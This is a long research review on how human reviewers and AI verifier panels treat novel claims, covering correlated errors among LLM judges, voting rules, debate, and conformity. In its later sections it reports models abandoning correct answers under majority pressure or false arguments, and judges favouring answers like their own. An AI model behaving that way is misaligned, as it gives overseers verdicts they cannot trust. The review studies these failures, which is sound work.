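If reviewers hold novel proposals to a higher standard, the novel proposals they fund should turn out better than the conventional ones they fund. Zhuang and Acuna (2019), in *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, linked 170,000 American grants to 920,000 papers and found a pattern consistent with this. They estimated that a fully novel grant raised the citations of each resulting paper by about 40% at the NIH and 160% at the National Science Foundation (NSF), compared with a fully incremental one. But papers from novel grants might attract more citations even if reviewers treated all proposals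 alike. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what the rejected proposals would have produced, and the data include only funded grants.

### Journal editors and novel papers

At journals, by contrast, one study found higher acceptance rates for more novel papers. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, obtained the review files of 20,538 papers submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physical-science journals. The journals accepted 32% of these papers. They accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, after adjustment for the journal and several features of the papers.

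The researchers measured novelty from each paper's reference list. For every pair of journals that a paper cites, they compared how often other papers cite the two together with how often this would happen if citations were shuffled at random. A paper is novel if its most unusual pairs (measured at the 10th percentile) are very unusual, and conventional if its typical pair (the median) is very common. A cell biology paper that cites mostly cell biology journals, plus a few from statistical physics, can score high on both.

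Conventionality brought a much larger advantage. The journals' acceptance rate was 19.9 percentage points higher for the most conventional fifth of papers than for the least conventional fifth, so the papers that did best generally combined a familiar core with a few unusual connections. *Cell*, however, accepted conventional papers less often. Papers that drew on a wide range of journals also did worse overall, which may reflect a dislike of interdisciplinary work.

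Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. They sent the most novel fifth of papers to reviewers 5.6 points more often than the least novel. The reviewers themselves showed no strong preference, except at the physical-science journals, where the most novel papers were 5.8 points more likely to get a favorable recommendation. In the final decision, among papers about which reviewers were equally enthusiastic, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 points more often, and at *Cell* 18.1 points more often. Editors may want novel papers because readers will find them interesting, which has little to do with whether the claims are true.

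There are two reasons not to read the 5.9 points as evidence that journals treat unexpected true claims fairly. The first is that the measure of novelty depends on which journals a paper cites, so a paper that contradicts what its field expects can still count as conventional if it cites only the field's usual journals. For example, a short paper announcing the Jacobian counterexample might cite only algebra journals.

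The second is missing data. Teplitskiy and colleagues needed a published version of each paper to calculate its novelty, but they could not find one for about half of the papers that *Cell* had rejected. If rejected novel papers are harder to trace, this could make novel papers look more likely to be accepted than they were. Suppose that a journal accepts 20 of 100 novel papers and 20 of 100 conventional ones, and that researchers later find half of the rejected novel papers and 60% of the rejected conventional ones. The acceptance rates in their data will be 33% and 29%, even though the true rates are equal. The researchers did compare the submitted and published versions of 2,778 *Cell* papers. The two versions had similar novelty scores, and novelty at submission also predicted acceptance. That check addresses changes made during review, but not papers that were never published.

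### Plans and finished results

Gross and Bergstrom offer an explanation for why reviewers mark down novel proposals when journals do not mark down novel papers, without assuming that anyone is prejudiced. In their model, as Teplitskiy and colleagues summarize it, scientists value ideas that change what they believe, and an idea can only do that if they doubt it at first. A finished paper has results that can overcome this doubt, which a proposal lacks.

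Suppose, for example, that reviewers think one hypothesis is 80% likely to be true and a more surprising one 10% likely. If they are judging plans, the surprising hypothesis does not look worth testing. Now suppose that both studies are complete, and each has produced evidence 50 times as likely if its hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the first hypothesis is now 99.5% likely and the second 85%, so the gap between them has shrunk from 70 percentage points to about 15. The second study has also raised the reviewers' estimate by about 75 points, compared with about 20 for the first, so reviewers who value surprise may now prefer it.

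Reviewers penalized novelty when they judged plans or applicants, but journal reviewers, who could see results, were roughly neutral. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) argue in *Conservatism Gets Funded?* that reviewers of finished papers learn to look for weaknesses because the authors have already set out the strengths. This habit gives a lopsided forecast when the same people review plans, because neither the strengths nor the weaknesses are fully known.

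The grant and journal studies are hard to compare, though, because they differ in their fields, their measures of novelty and the people making the decisions, and any of these could produce the contrast. Many novel projects also fail before anyone writes them up, so the novel papers that reach a journal may be better on average than the novel proposals that reach a funder. Gross and Bergstrom's model also doesn't explain why editors favored novelty among papers that reviewers had liked equally. A cleaner test would show the same ideas to some reviewers as plans and to others as finished studies, but none of these studies did that.

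### Rejected papers that later succeeded

Journals have rejected many important papers. *Nature*, for example, rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, for being "too removed from reality". Such stories show that reviewers sometimes reject excellent novel work, but not how often, because nobody collects the cases in which a journal rightly accepted a strange paper.

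Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, avoided this problem by following every manuscript in a fixed set of 1,008 submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62 of them, and 757 of the other 946 later appeared elsewhere, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014). Papers with better reviewer scores generally went on to receive more citations. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, and editors had rejected 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

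The journals' rejection of all 14 papers is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because they rejected nearly everything. If they had picked their 62 papers by lottery from the 819 that were eventually published, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. But they did better than a lottery on ordinary papers, so one would expect them to have accepted a few of the best ones too, and their failure to do so suggests that exceptional papers are harder to recognize. The result provides little evidence about novelty, which the study did not measure with anything like keywords or references. An editor may also reject a good paper because it falls outside the journal's subject. More broadly, most rejections look sensible. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts went on to gain about 40% as many citations as the median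 paper in the journal that finally published them.

Citations are especially hard to use as a measure of novel work because they arrive late. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined 661,643 papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if it cited pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. Only 11% of the papers cited any such pair. They called a paper highly novel if its novelty score was in the top 1% of its field.

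Over 15 years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds than papers without new pairs of being among the most-cited 1% in their field. They also had 15% higher odds of landing among the least-cited tenth rather than in the middle, which supports the idea that novel research is a gamble. Yet when Wang and colleagues counted citations over less than three years, the highly novel papers were *less* likely to be among the top 1%. A study that checks reviewers' decisions against early citations could therefore conclude that they were right to reject novel work, and a longer follow-up could reverse the conclusion. (Haining Wang's test of a rule that lets one enthusiastic reviewer rescue a rejected paper used periods of two and three years.)

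The late recognition came mostly from other fields, where highly novel papers had nearly twice the odds of being among the most cited. In their own field, from which editors usually draw reviewers, they had no clear advantage even after 15 years. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of average citations, was about 17% lower than for comparable papers. This does not necessarily contradict the preference for novelty that Teplitskiy and colleagues found, because Wang and colleagues saw only where papers ended up and could not tell whether leading journals had rejected them or their authors had sent them elsewhere.

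### Combining reviewers' judgments

The evidence so far concerns the doubts of individual reviewers or the final decisions of editors. A panel also combines judgments, but Boudreau and colleagues write that no amount of averaging can fix a discount that most reviewers apply to novel proposals.

Averaging scores from more evaluators can make such a discount more decisive. In this experiment, scores varied by about 1.7 points after the researchers accounted for overall differences between proposals and between evaluators. Suppose that two proposals have equal merit, but every evaluator marks the novel one down by one point. If one evaluator scores each proposal and the remaining variation is random, the novel proposal will score lower about 66% of the time. With 14 evaluators per proposal, the average in this experiment, the random variation mostly cancels out and the novel proposal will score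 lower 94% of the time.

The available data don't support some researchers' suspicion that reviewers disagree more about novel work. Such disagreement would make novel work fail more often when a journal or funder wants every reviewer to be favorable, even if its average score were just as high. Teplitskiy and colleagues found about the same disagreement at every level of novelty, both at *Cell*, where a paper nearly needs a consensus, and at the physical-science journals. Boudreau and colleagues also found no extra spread in scores for novel work.

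Disagreement among reviewers may depend more on risk or presentation. Haining Wang describes an experiment in which 605 experienced reviewers gave more varied scores to statements about riskier projects. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, studied 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* and their published reviews. Promotional language was associated with disagreement about a paper's novelty only when the paper was moderately novel. For highly novel papers, stronger promotion was associated with more favorable comments. The sample includes only accepted papers, so it leaves out any that reviewers disliked enough to block.

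Reviewers who see one another's opinions may also change their own. Lane and colleagues tested this in two grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. Evaluators scored a proposal alone, then saw scores attributed to other reviewers and could revise their own. The researchers varied the scores they showed, so that some evaluators saw higher scores than their own and others saw lower ones. Evaluators who saw lower scores reduced theirs by more than those who saw higher scores raised theirs. In the second competition, evaluators also explained their revisions, and those who had seen lower scores tended to go back and look for more weaknesses.

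The result is a lower average score for any proposal that divides its reviewers. For example, two reviewers might give a proposal 8 and 4. If the first comes down by one point after they compare scores and the second goes up by half a point, the average drops from 6 to 5.75. A proposal with two scores of 6 would stay at 6. This effect would widen a novelty penalty if novel proposals divided reviewers more than others do, which the studies above did not find. It could also widen the penalty if novel proposals were more likely to get one very harsh reviewer.

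Real panel meetings have modest effects. In the studies that Wang reviews, two panels that discussed the same 65 proposals agreed with each other no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores did. Discussion at NIH-style panels brought the members of each panel closer to agreement but moved different panels further apart. It also moved about one application in ten across the funding line, more often downward than upward. These results do not distinguish novel applications from others.

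Rewarding reviewers for agreement could do more harm than discussion does. In 2013 the NSF tried having applicants review one another's proposals, with a bonus for the quality of their reviews. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) argues that such a bonus discourages reviewers from supporting a risky proposal if they expect the group to dislike it. A reviewer might then recognize a good unusual idea and still vote against it. This argument is based on incentives rather than a measured effect, but it would apply equally to AI verifiers trained to match the majority verdict.

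### From human reviewers to AI panels

None of these figures can replace the invented acceptance rates in the voting calculations. The evaluators at the medical school rated potential impact, and nobody later established which hypotheses were true. Journal editors have limited space, and rejecting a correct paper because they judge it unimportant is not a false rejection. Citations come closer to showing later whether a claim was true, but scientists cite some false claims heavily and ignore many true ones. The studies also don't measure how hard each claim was to check, so they can't control for it.

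These studies also don't show the effect of requiring reviewers to agree. The medical school ranked proposals by average score, journal editors used their own discretion, and Lane and colleagues changed what reviewers saw without changing how many had to approve. Anyone with the individual scores could apply several voting rules to the same reviews and compare how much novel work each rule accepts. That would isolate the rule's effect on acceptance, but it wouldn't show how many of the rejected novel claims were true.

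The contrast between plans and results probably carries over best to AI verifiers, because it depends on what evidence a reviewer has rather than on human psychology. An AI verifier usually receives a finished proof, program or analysis, which puts it in the position of a journal reviewer, but this helps only if it can follow the evidence. In the imagined panel on the Jacobian counterexample, the model that did the algebra correctly was reviewing a result. The model that did no algebra judged the map by how likely it seemed beforehand, as a grant reviewer judges a plan. If this explanation is right, a verifier's novelty penalty should grow as the check gets harder to finish.

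## How often AI verifiers make the same mistakes

A panel can still reach the right verdict when one verifier can't finish a check, as long as enough of the others can. It therefore needs members that fail on different claims. Several research groups have measured how often models fail on the same items, mostly using test questions with known answers, and found a large overlap.

### Nine judges with two votes

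Kohli tested nine models on natural language inference, using 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, each item has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model says whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "A man is asleep on a train" contradicts "the man is reading". In the third dataset, the model picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

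Kohli calculated the error correlation for each of the 36 pairs of judges, and the average on the first dataset was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics, where people in the same neighborhood tend to give similar answers, turns this into the effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation),

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. At a correlation of zero, nine judges would count as nine votes, and at a correlation of one, they would count as a single vote. Adding judges doesn't help much, because n_eff can never exceed 1 divided by the mean correlation, which is about 2.6 here. Five judges already provide 1.95 votes. On the other two datasets, the nine judges were worth 2.35 and 2.48 votes.

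To measure how much shared mistakes reduce a panel's accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel whose judges had the same error rates as the real ones on easy, medium and hard items but made their errors independently. The simulated panel labeled 94% of the first dataset correctly and the real one 72%, a gap of 22 percentage points. The gaps on the other two datasets were 14 and 7.6 points.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the first dataset (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, we would expect less than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time, so about one unanimous verdict in 11 was wrong, compared with about one in 5,000 for independent judges.

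Some of these answers may not be mistakes, since on 22 of the 51 items, fewer than half of the people had chosen the label that Kohli counted as correct. But ambiguity explains only part of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Treating the human majority view as the truth is reasonable for everyday sentences, but it would not work for novel true claims. In June 2026, a poll of mathematicians could not have given the right label for the Jacobian counterexample, so a study that scored verifiers against that poll could count a correct acceptance as an error.

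The overlap was also hard to remove. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the replies changed the effective number of votes by at most 0.03. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. The two judges with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies (correlation 0.60), and a panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had an effective number of votes of only 1.93.

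### Counting the same votes differently

Kohli tested two other ways of counting the votes to see whether they could recover some of the lost accuracy. The first gave more weight to judges with a better record, which raised accuracy on the first dataset from 72.0% to 72.2%. The second, Dawid–Skene, works without the correct answers because it estimates each judge's reliability from its agreement with the others. It lowered accuracy to 70.7%. The method works poorly when judges share mistakes, since a judge that makes the same mistake as the others looks reliable. Its best result was on the third dataset, where it closed about 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

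A third method chose weights so that correlated errors would cancel out. It closed 21% of the gap on a separate test in which judges picked the better of two replies, but on the third dataset it did worse than a plain majority. Meanwhile, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 points on the second dataset and by 2.5 on the third. (A user would need some correct answers to know which judge that was.)

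*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of combining answers on four sets of two-choice questions, covering common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and events that happened after the models' training. Five open-weight models each answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. The methods were a plain majority, the most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by how popular each voter expected the answer to be, and the Surprisingly Popular rule. No method was consistently better than a single answer from a single model. On the questions about later events, all five methods performed at chance, as one would expect if none of the models had useful information to pool.

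The Surprisingly Popular rule is the most relevant of these because it is designed to pick the correct answer even when only a minority of voters give it. Each voter answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. The rule then picks the answer that received more votes than the voters predicted. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose that 80% of voters wrongly say yes and expect 95% of all voters to do the same. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 80% to say yes. On average, voters predict 92% for "yes" and 8% for "no". Since "no" actually gets 20% of the votes, the rule picks it.

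The rule could also accept the Jacobian counterexample in the imagined panel, where one verifier accepts it and two reject it. Suppose the two expect 5% of verifiers to accept it, and the one that did the algebra expects 30%. The actual share, 33%, is higher than the average prediction, 13%, so the rule accepts the claim. However, a confused verifier that accepted a false claim and expected to be outvoted would produce the same numbers. The rule works only if a minority of voters know the answer and also know that most others don't.

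Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no reliable sign of such a minority among their models. On the expert questions, the opposite of the rule's recommendation would have been right 80% of the time. They write in the paper's appendix that the rule brought large gains on these questions, but the results for individual models don't show any. The rule scored between 8% and 29%, about the same as a plain majority vote.

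The study had only 35 expert questions, which came from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. The benchmark's makers had removed questions that leading models could answer, so a panel of models was likely to do badly on the rest. The study also used only open-weight models, and none of the strongest systems. It shows that the rule can fail when none of the voters can answer the question, but it provides little evidence about panels in which one verifier has done the algebra.

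The same researchers also tested whether models agree on questions with no correct answer. They gave the models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each. Some pairs still agreed more often than they would by chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this, so the models must have similar default preferences. But a shared preference for one letter may have little to do with how models judge a proof.

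Voting also fell short of the best single model in a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Voting was still useful to anyone who didn't know which model to trust, because the models averaged only about 75%.

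At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but that seems too generous. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. The vote count doesn't show whether a lone correct vote reflects knowledge or luck.

### From the first measurements to current models

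The finding that models share mistakes comes largely from two papers published in 2025. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of the overlap arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but shared errors weaken a panel whatever their cause. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

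Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. This correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

Tests on models from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, collected answers from 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). Chen also posed 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 questions (12.7%). When they could choose from a list, at least one model got each question right, probably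 because some guessed correctly. A verifier that can only accept or reject a claim can also be right by luck, which may hide how often a whole panel has failed to understand the claim.

Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together, which is a weakness of the effective number of votes. For example, suppose three verifiers are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. The formula gives three effective votes, but the panel's majority could be right 75% of the time or only 25%. It is right 75% of the time if either all three verifiers are wrong or exactly one is, with each of the four possible patterns equally likely. The figure drops to 25% if either none is wrong or exactly two are, again with the four patterns equally likely. The effective number of votes is a useful warning, but measuring how often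 a panel is wrong requires counting its wrong verdicts.

Models that work differently may still share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Jev, a system that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. The researchers selected 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes in grading essays, chatbot replies and similar texts, then had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade the same items. These models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Using each company's more expensive model barely changed this. Human raters had disagreed with one another on most of the 84 items, so some of the answers counted as mistakes may be defensible.

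In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed what had gone wrong in 100 mathematics tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with one another was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with human experts' consensus diagnoses was only 0.52 to 0.60. Judging the models only by their agreement with one another would have made them seem more reliable than they were.

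*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions and found that a model was more likely to be right when its repeated answers agreed. But the link was weak, and it was least useful for the most consistent of the leading models, which was overconfident.

A panel can still be useful when its effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops. The combinations' errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, so together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every one of its members. One reason other panels do worse than their best member is that weaker models outvote it. When Chen compared models of similar accuracy, a group of different models beat repeated answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average.

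### Shared acceptances and shared rejections

These results show that a panel's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but not that panels are biased against novel claims, since verifiers can also make the same mistake by accepting a false claim.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured how often verifiers accept the same false claim. Zhou and Lin took true factual claims and made false copies by changing a number or swapping a name. Three small models then judged the claims from memory. All three accepted the same false claim 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent when a number was wrong, and 18.1 times as often when a name was wrong. Yet the error correlation was slightly lower for names (0.37) than for numbers (0.40), which again shows that an average correlation is a poor guide to unanimous mistakes. The unanimous false acceptances disappeared when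 Zhou and Lin gave the models a trusted reference text, but a new claim may not have one.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two verifiers accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the false-acceptance rates of the two verifiers and ρ is the correlation between these errors. With rates of 10% and Kohli's correlation of 0.391, both verifiers accept 4.5% of false claims, compared with 1% if they were independent. The formula works equally well for false rejections. If each of two verifiers rejects 40% of novel truths, as in the earlier voting example, the same correlation means that both reject 25% of them instead of 16%. But Kohli's figure comes from everyday sentences, and verifiers could share their errors more or less strongly on novel truths. As the voting calculations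 showed, the panel effect depends heavily on whether the shared errors fall on novel claims in particular.

The formula also explains why mixing models from different companies may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. Lowering the correlation doesn't change the first term, p₁p₂, so two inaccurate verifiers will still often accept the same false claim.

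Gorbett and colleagues also found that the models tended to accept claims in their written answers. Both models in a pair accepted 30% of false claims. This fell to 13% after the researchers raised the threshold for a "yes" so that each model accepted as many claims as its internal readout did. A panel with this tendency might accept many novel truths along with many novel falsehoods.

Other judges tend to be harsh. In six of the seven graded datasets that Rao and Callison-Burch used, Jev and all three language models gave lower average ratings than the human raters did. On essays by people learning English, the human raters gave one of the top two scores 36% of the time, while no version of Jev and no language model did so more than about 4% of the time. But these ratings measure quality rather than truth, and the gap may exist because the human raters followed conventions that nobody had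 explained to the models.

Two of the 2025 results suggest how shared errors could lead verifiers to reject unexpected true claims. Kim and colleagues found that a judge that grades other models by comparing their answers with its own underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks correct answers wrong on the questions it gets wrong. In the Jacobian example, the verifier that does no algebra makes this mistake, while one that follows the argument step by step can avoid it.

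Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). This preference could count against novel true claims that are unlike anything the verifier would have produced. Neither study compared novel claims with conventional ones, so this remains a hypothesis.

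One question on the Colombian test comes closer. It concerned a 2024 ruling by the country's Constitutional Court, and only one of the 15 models answered it correctly. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to the ruling being too recent for the models' training data, although the newest of the models had probably been trained on later texts. One question can't establish a pattern, and the models had to answer from memory, whereas a verifier would normally be able to read the ruling.

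## Correct minorities in votes and debates among AI models

The one model that answered the Colombian question correctly would have lost a vote among the 15. Several research groups have measured how often a correct minority is outvoted, and whether it wins more often when the models discuss the question first. They used questions with standard answers, so their results concern answers that few models give rather than new claims.

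### When the lone model is right

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested three inexpensive models from different companies: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The 1,754 questions came from six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Each model first answered alone, then went through two rounds of reading the others' answers and reasoning and answering again. The vote counted the final answers.

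The vote split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the lone model was right in 175 of those splits (25.5%). Majority voting answered 74.3% of all questions correctly. Siding with the lone model whenever it was right would have raised that to 84.3%.

Following the majority is still the better choice when all that is known is that the vote has split, because the lone model was wrong in the other 511 splits. He and colleagues calculate that always siding with the lone model would have lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. The count leaves out any correct minority that switched to the majority's answer during the discussion.

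Unanimous panels were not always more accurate than split ones. One of the benchmarks, WinoGrande, offers only two answers per question, so the accuracy of the unanimous votes can be worked out. The majority was right in 129 of the 150 splits (86%), and the unanimous panel was right on about 152 of the other 182 questions (84%). Some of those unanimous votes may have occurred because models dropped a correct answer.

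### Deciding when to overturn the vote

He and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize splits in which the lone model is right. It uses decision trees rather than a language model, and its input is 22 features of the debate record. These include how often each model changed its answer, whether the lone model held its position and brought new arguments, and how much support each side's reasoning received. GPT-4o, which was not given the correct answer, produced eight of the features by assessing the arguments. The classifier estimates the probability that the lone model is right and overturns the vote if the estimate passes a threshold.

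The classifier overturned 48 votes, 39 of them correctly (81.2% precision). Accuracy rose by 1.71 points, but 136 of the 175 correct minorities still lost. The classifier did best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its reversals were right. He and colleagues think this is because a correct minority in mathematics leaves clear traces, such as a new calculation step or a comment pointing out an arithmetic error in the majority's work.

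They also gave the debate records to GPT-4o and asked it to pick the right answer. It overturned 164 votes, 70 correctly and 94 wrongly, so accuracy fell by 1.37 points. He and colleagues attribute the drop to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating models. That may be part of the explanation, but the judge did better than chance, since 43% of its reversals were right, compared with the 25.5% expected from overturning splits at random. Reversals raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Unlike the classifier, which acted only above a threshold chosen to maximize the gain, the judge had no threshold. It might have done better if it had given a probability and intervened only when it was confident.

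He and colleagues chose the thresholds in a way that inflates the classifier's measured gains. They trained it on four fifths of the splits and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every split had a prediction, which is sound practice. But they then used those same predictions both to pick the threshold with the largest gain on each benchmark and to score the result. A high enough threshold overturns nothing and so cannot lower accuracy, so the best of 91 candidates was unlikely to show a loss. The rise in accuracy on all six benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the classifier helps. On WinoGrande, the chosen threshold of 0.94 produced a single reversal.

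With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain falls from 1.71 to 1.08 points. Even that is probably too high, because He and colleagues also chose this threshold after seeing the results. They repeated the whole procedure with 20 random seeds and found a gain each time, but this doesn't remove the bias if every repeat chose its thresholds in the same way. They acknowledge that some of the gains may come from lucky thresholds.

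It is unclear whether the method would correct a panel that rejected a novel true claim. The three features the classifier used most all measure how much support each side's reasoning received from the other models. If the other verifiers distrust an unexpected result, the one that checked it correctly may get little support, and the classifier would then leave the vote unchanged.

### What discussion adds to a vote

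Theorists disagree about whether discussion should help. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models each participant as updating its beliefs after hearing the others, and proves that the group's average belief in the correct answer forms a martingale, so discussion may raise or lower the average in a particular case but doesn't change its expected value. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, who model debate differently and find conditions under which it beats a majority vote.

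Under the martingale result, if one verifier in a panel of three starts out right and the panel talks until everyone agrees, it ends up right one third of the time, whereas an immediate majority vote would always be wrong. If two start out right, the panel ends up right two thirds of the time, whereas a vote would always be right. Discussion therefore lets some correct minorities prevail but also overturns some correct majorities, and overall the panel is exactly as accurate as a single verifier. In the earlier three-verifier example, the panel would therefore have a slightly smaller novelty penalty than under a majority vote, but it would accept more false claims.

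Real debates can do much better than this. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave teams of models logic puzzles in which every character is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). The teams had to work out each character's role from what the characters said. They discussed one character at a time, and each model could then revise its answer. On puzzles with four characters, the share solved completely rose from 17% before discussion to 69% after. With eight characters, it rose from 3% to 36%.

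The outcome depended heavily on whether the majority was right. Models in a correct majority before a round of discussion were right after it more than 97% of the time. Among models in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% in one of its teams. The 3.6% measures how rarely a weak model leaves a mistaken majority, which matters because a correct minority needs to win such models over. *Minority Sentinel* cites it as a sign that models abandon correct judgments, but these models were wrong before the discussion began. Wu and colleagues found that reversals from a wrong majority to the right answer were rare, but that no other kind of change was more strongly associated with solving the puzzle.

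The puzzles may suit discussion unusually well, because a model can test any proposed solution against the characters' statements. The experiment also had no comparison group of models that attempted the puzzle a second time alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra reasoning rather than from the other models.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included that comparison. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, and disagreed on just over 1,000 of them. Each copy then answered the disputed questions again under three separate conditions. In one, it saw only its own earlier answer and a request to reconsider. In another, it also saw the other copies' answers, and in the third, their answers and reasoning.

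When the copies reconsidered alone, they changed 37% of their answers on MMLU-Pro and 39% on a set of graduate-level science questions. When they saw the others' answers, they changed 47% on MMLU-Pro. A researcher who hadn't also tested the copies alone could have attributed all of those changes to the group's influence. Hao and colleagues count a change as strict conformity only if a copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to another copy's answer after seeing it. This happened in 960 of the 3,277 cases where the copy had kept its answer alone (29.3%), and at almost the same rate on the science questions.

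Conformity corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong. Of the 960 switches, 349 replaced a wrong answer with the right one, 295 did the reverse, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Discussion did not make the majority vote more accurate than reconsidering alone did. The vote was right on 76.2% of all questions at first, and on 77.35% both after the copies reconsidered alone and after they read one another's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected 107 majority verdicts and made another 107 wrong, as expected if the martingale result held.

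### How often correct minorities give way

In 98 cases in the same experiment, a copy had the right answer and kept it when it reconsidered alone, but none of the other four copies agreed. It switched to a wrong answer 68% of the time when it saw only their answers, and 96% of the time when it also saw their reasoning. When copies saw only answers, the rate fell to 42% if one other copy agreed, 22% if two did, and 6% if three did.

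These rates come from questions on which the copies already disagreed, and they are much lower on easier questions. In another test, Hao and colleagues took 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly. They told each model that three others favored a particular wrong answer and one favored the right one. GPT-4o gave up its correct answer only 5% of the time and Qwen3-Plus 3%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) similarly reports that each of 12 models conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for it. Asking the models to reason step by step cut conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. A verifier may therefore be more likely to keep its verdict when the rest of the panel disagrees if it has found a short, conclusive check than if it is only fairly sure of a long proof.

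Arguments can mislead models as well as inform them. Hao and colleagues showed models a wrong answer from one other participant, in 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to sway. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it came alone, and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible but false argument. Adding the false argument also raised the rate for Qwen3-Plus (from 23% to 54%) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (from 20% to 37%). A verifier that wrongly reports a flaw in a proof gives the other verifiers this kind of argument.

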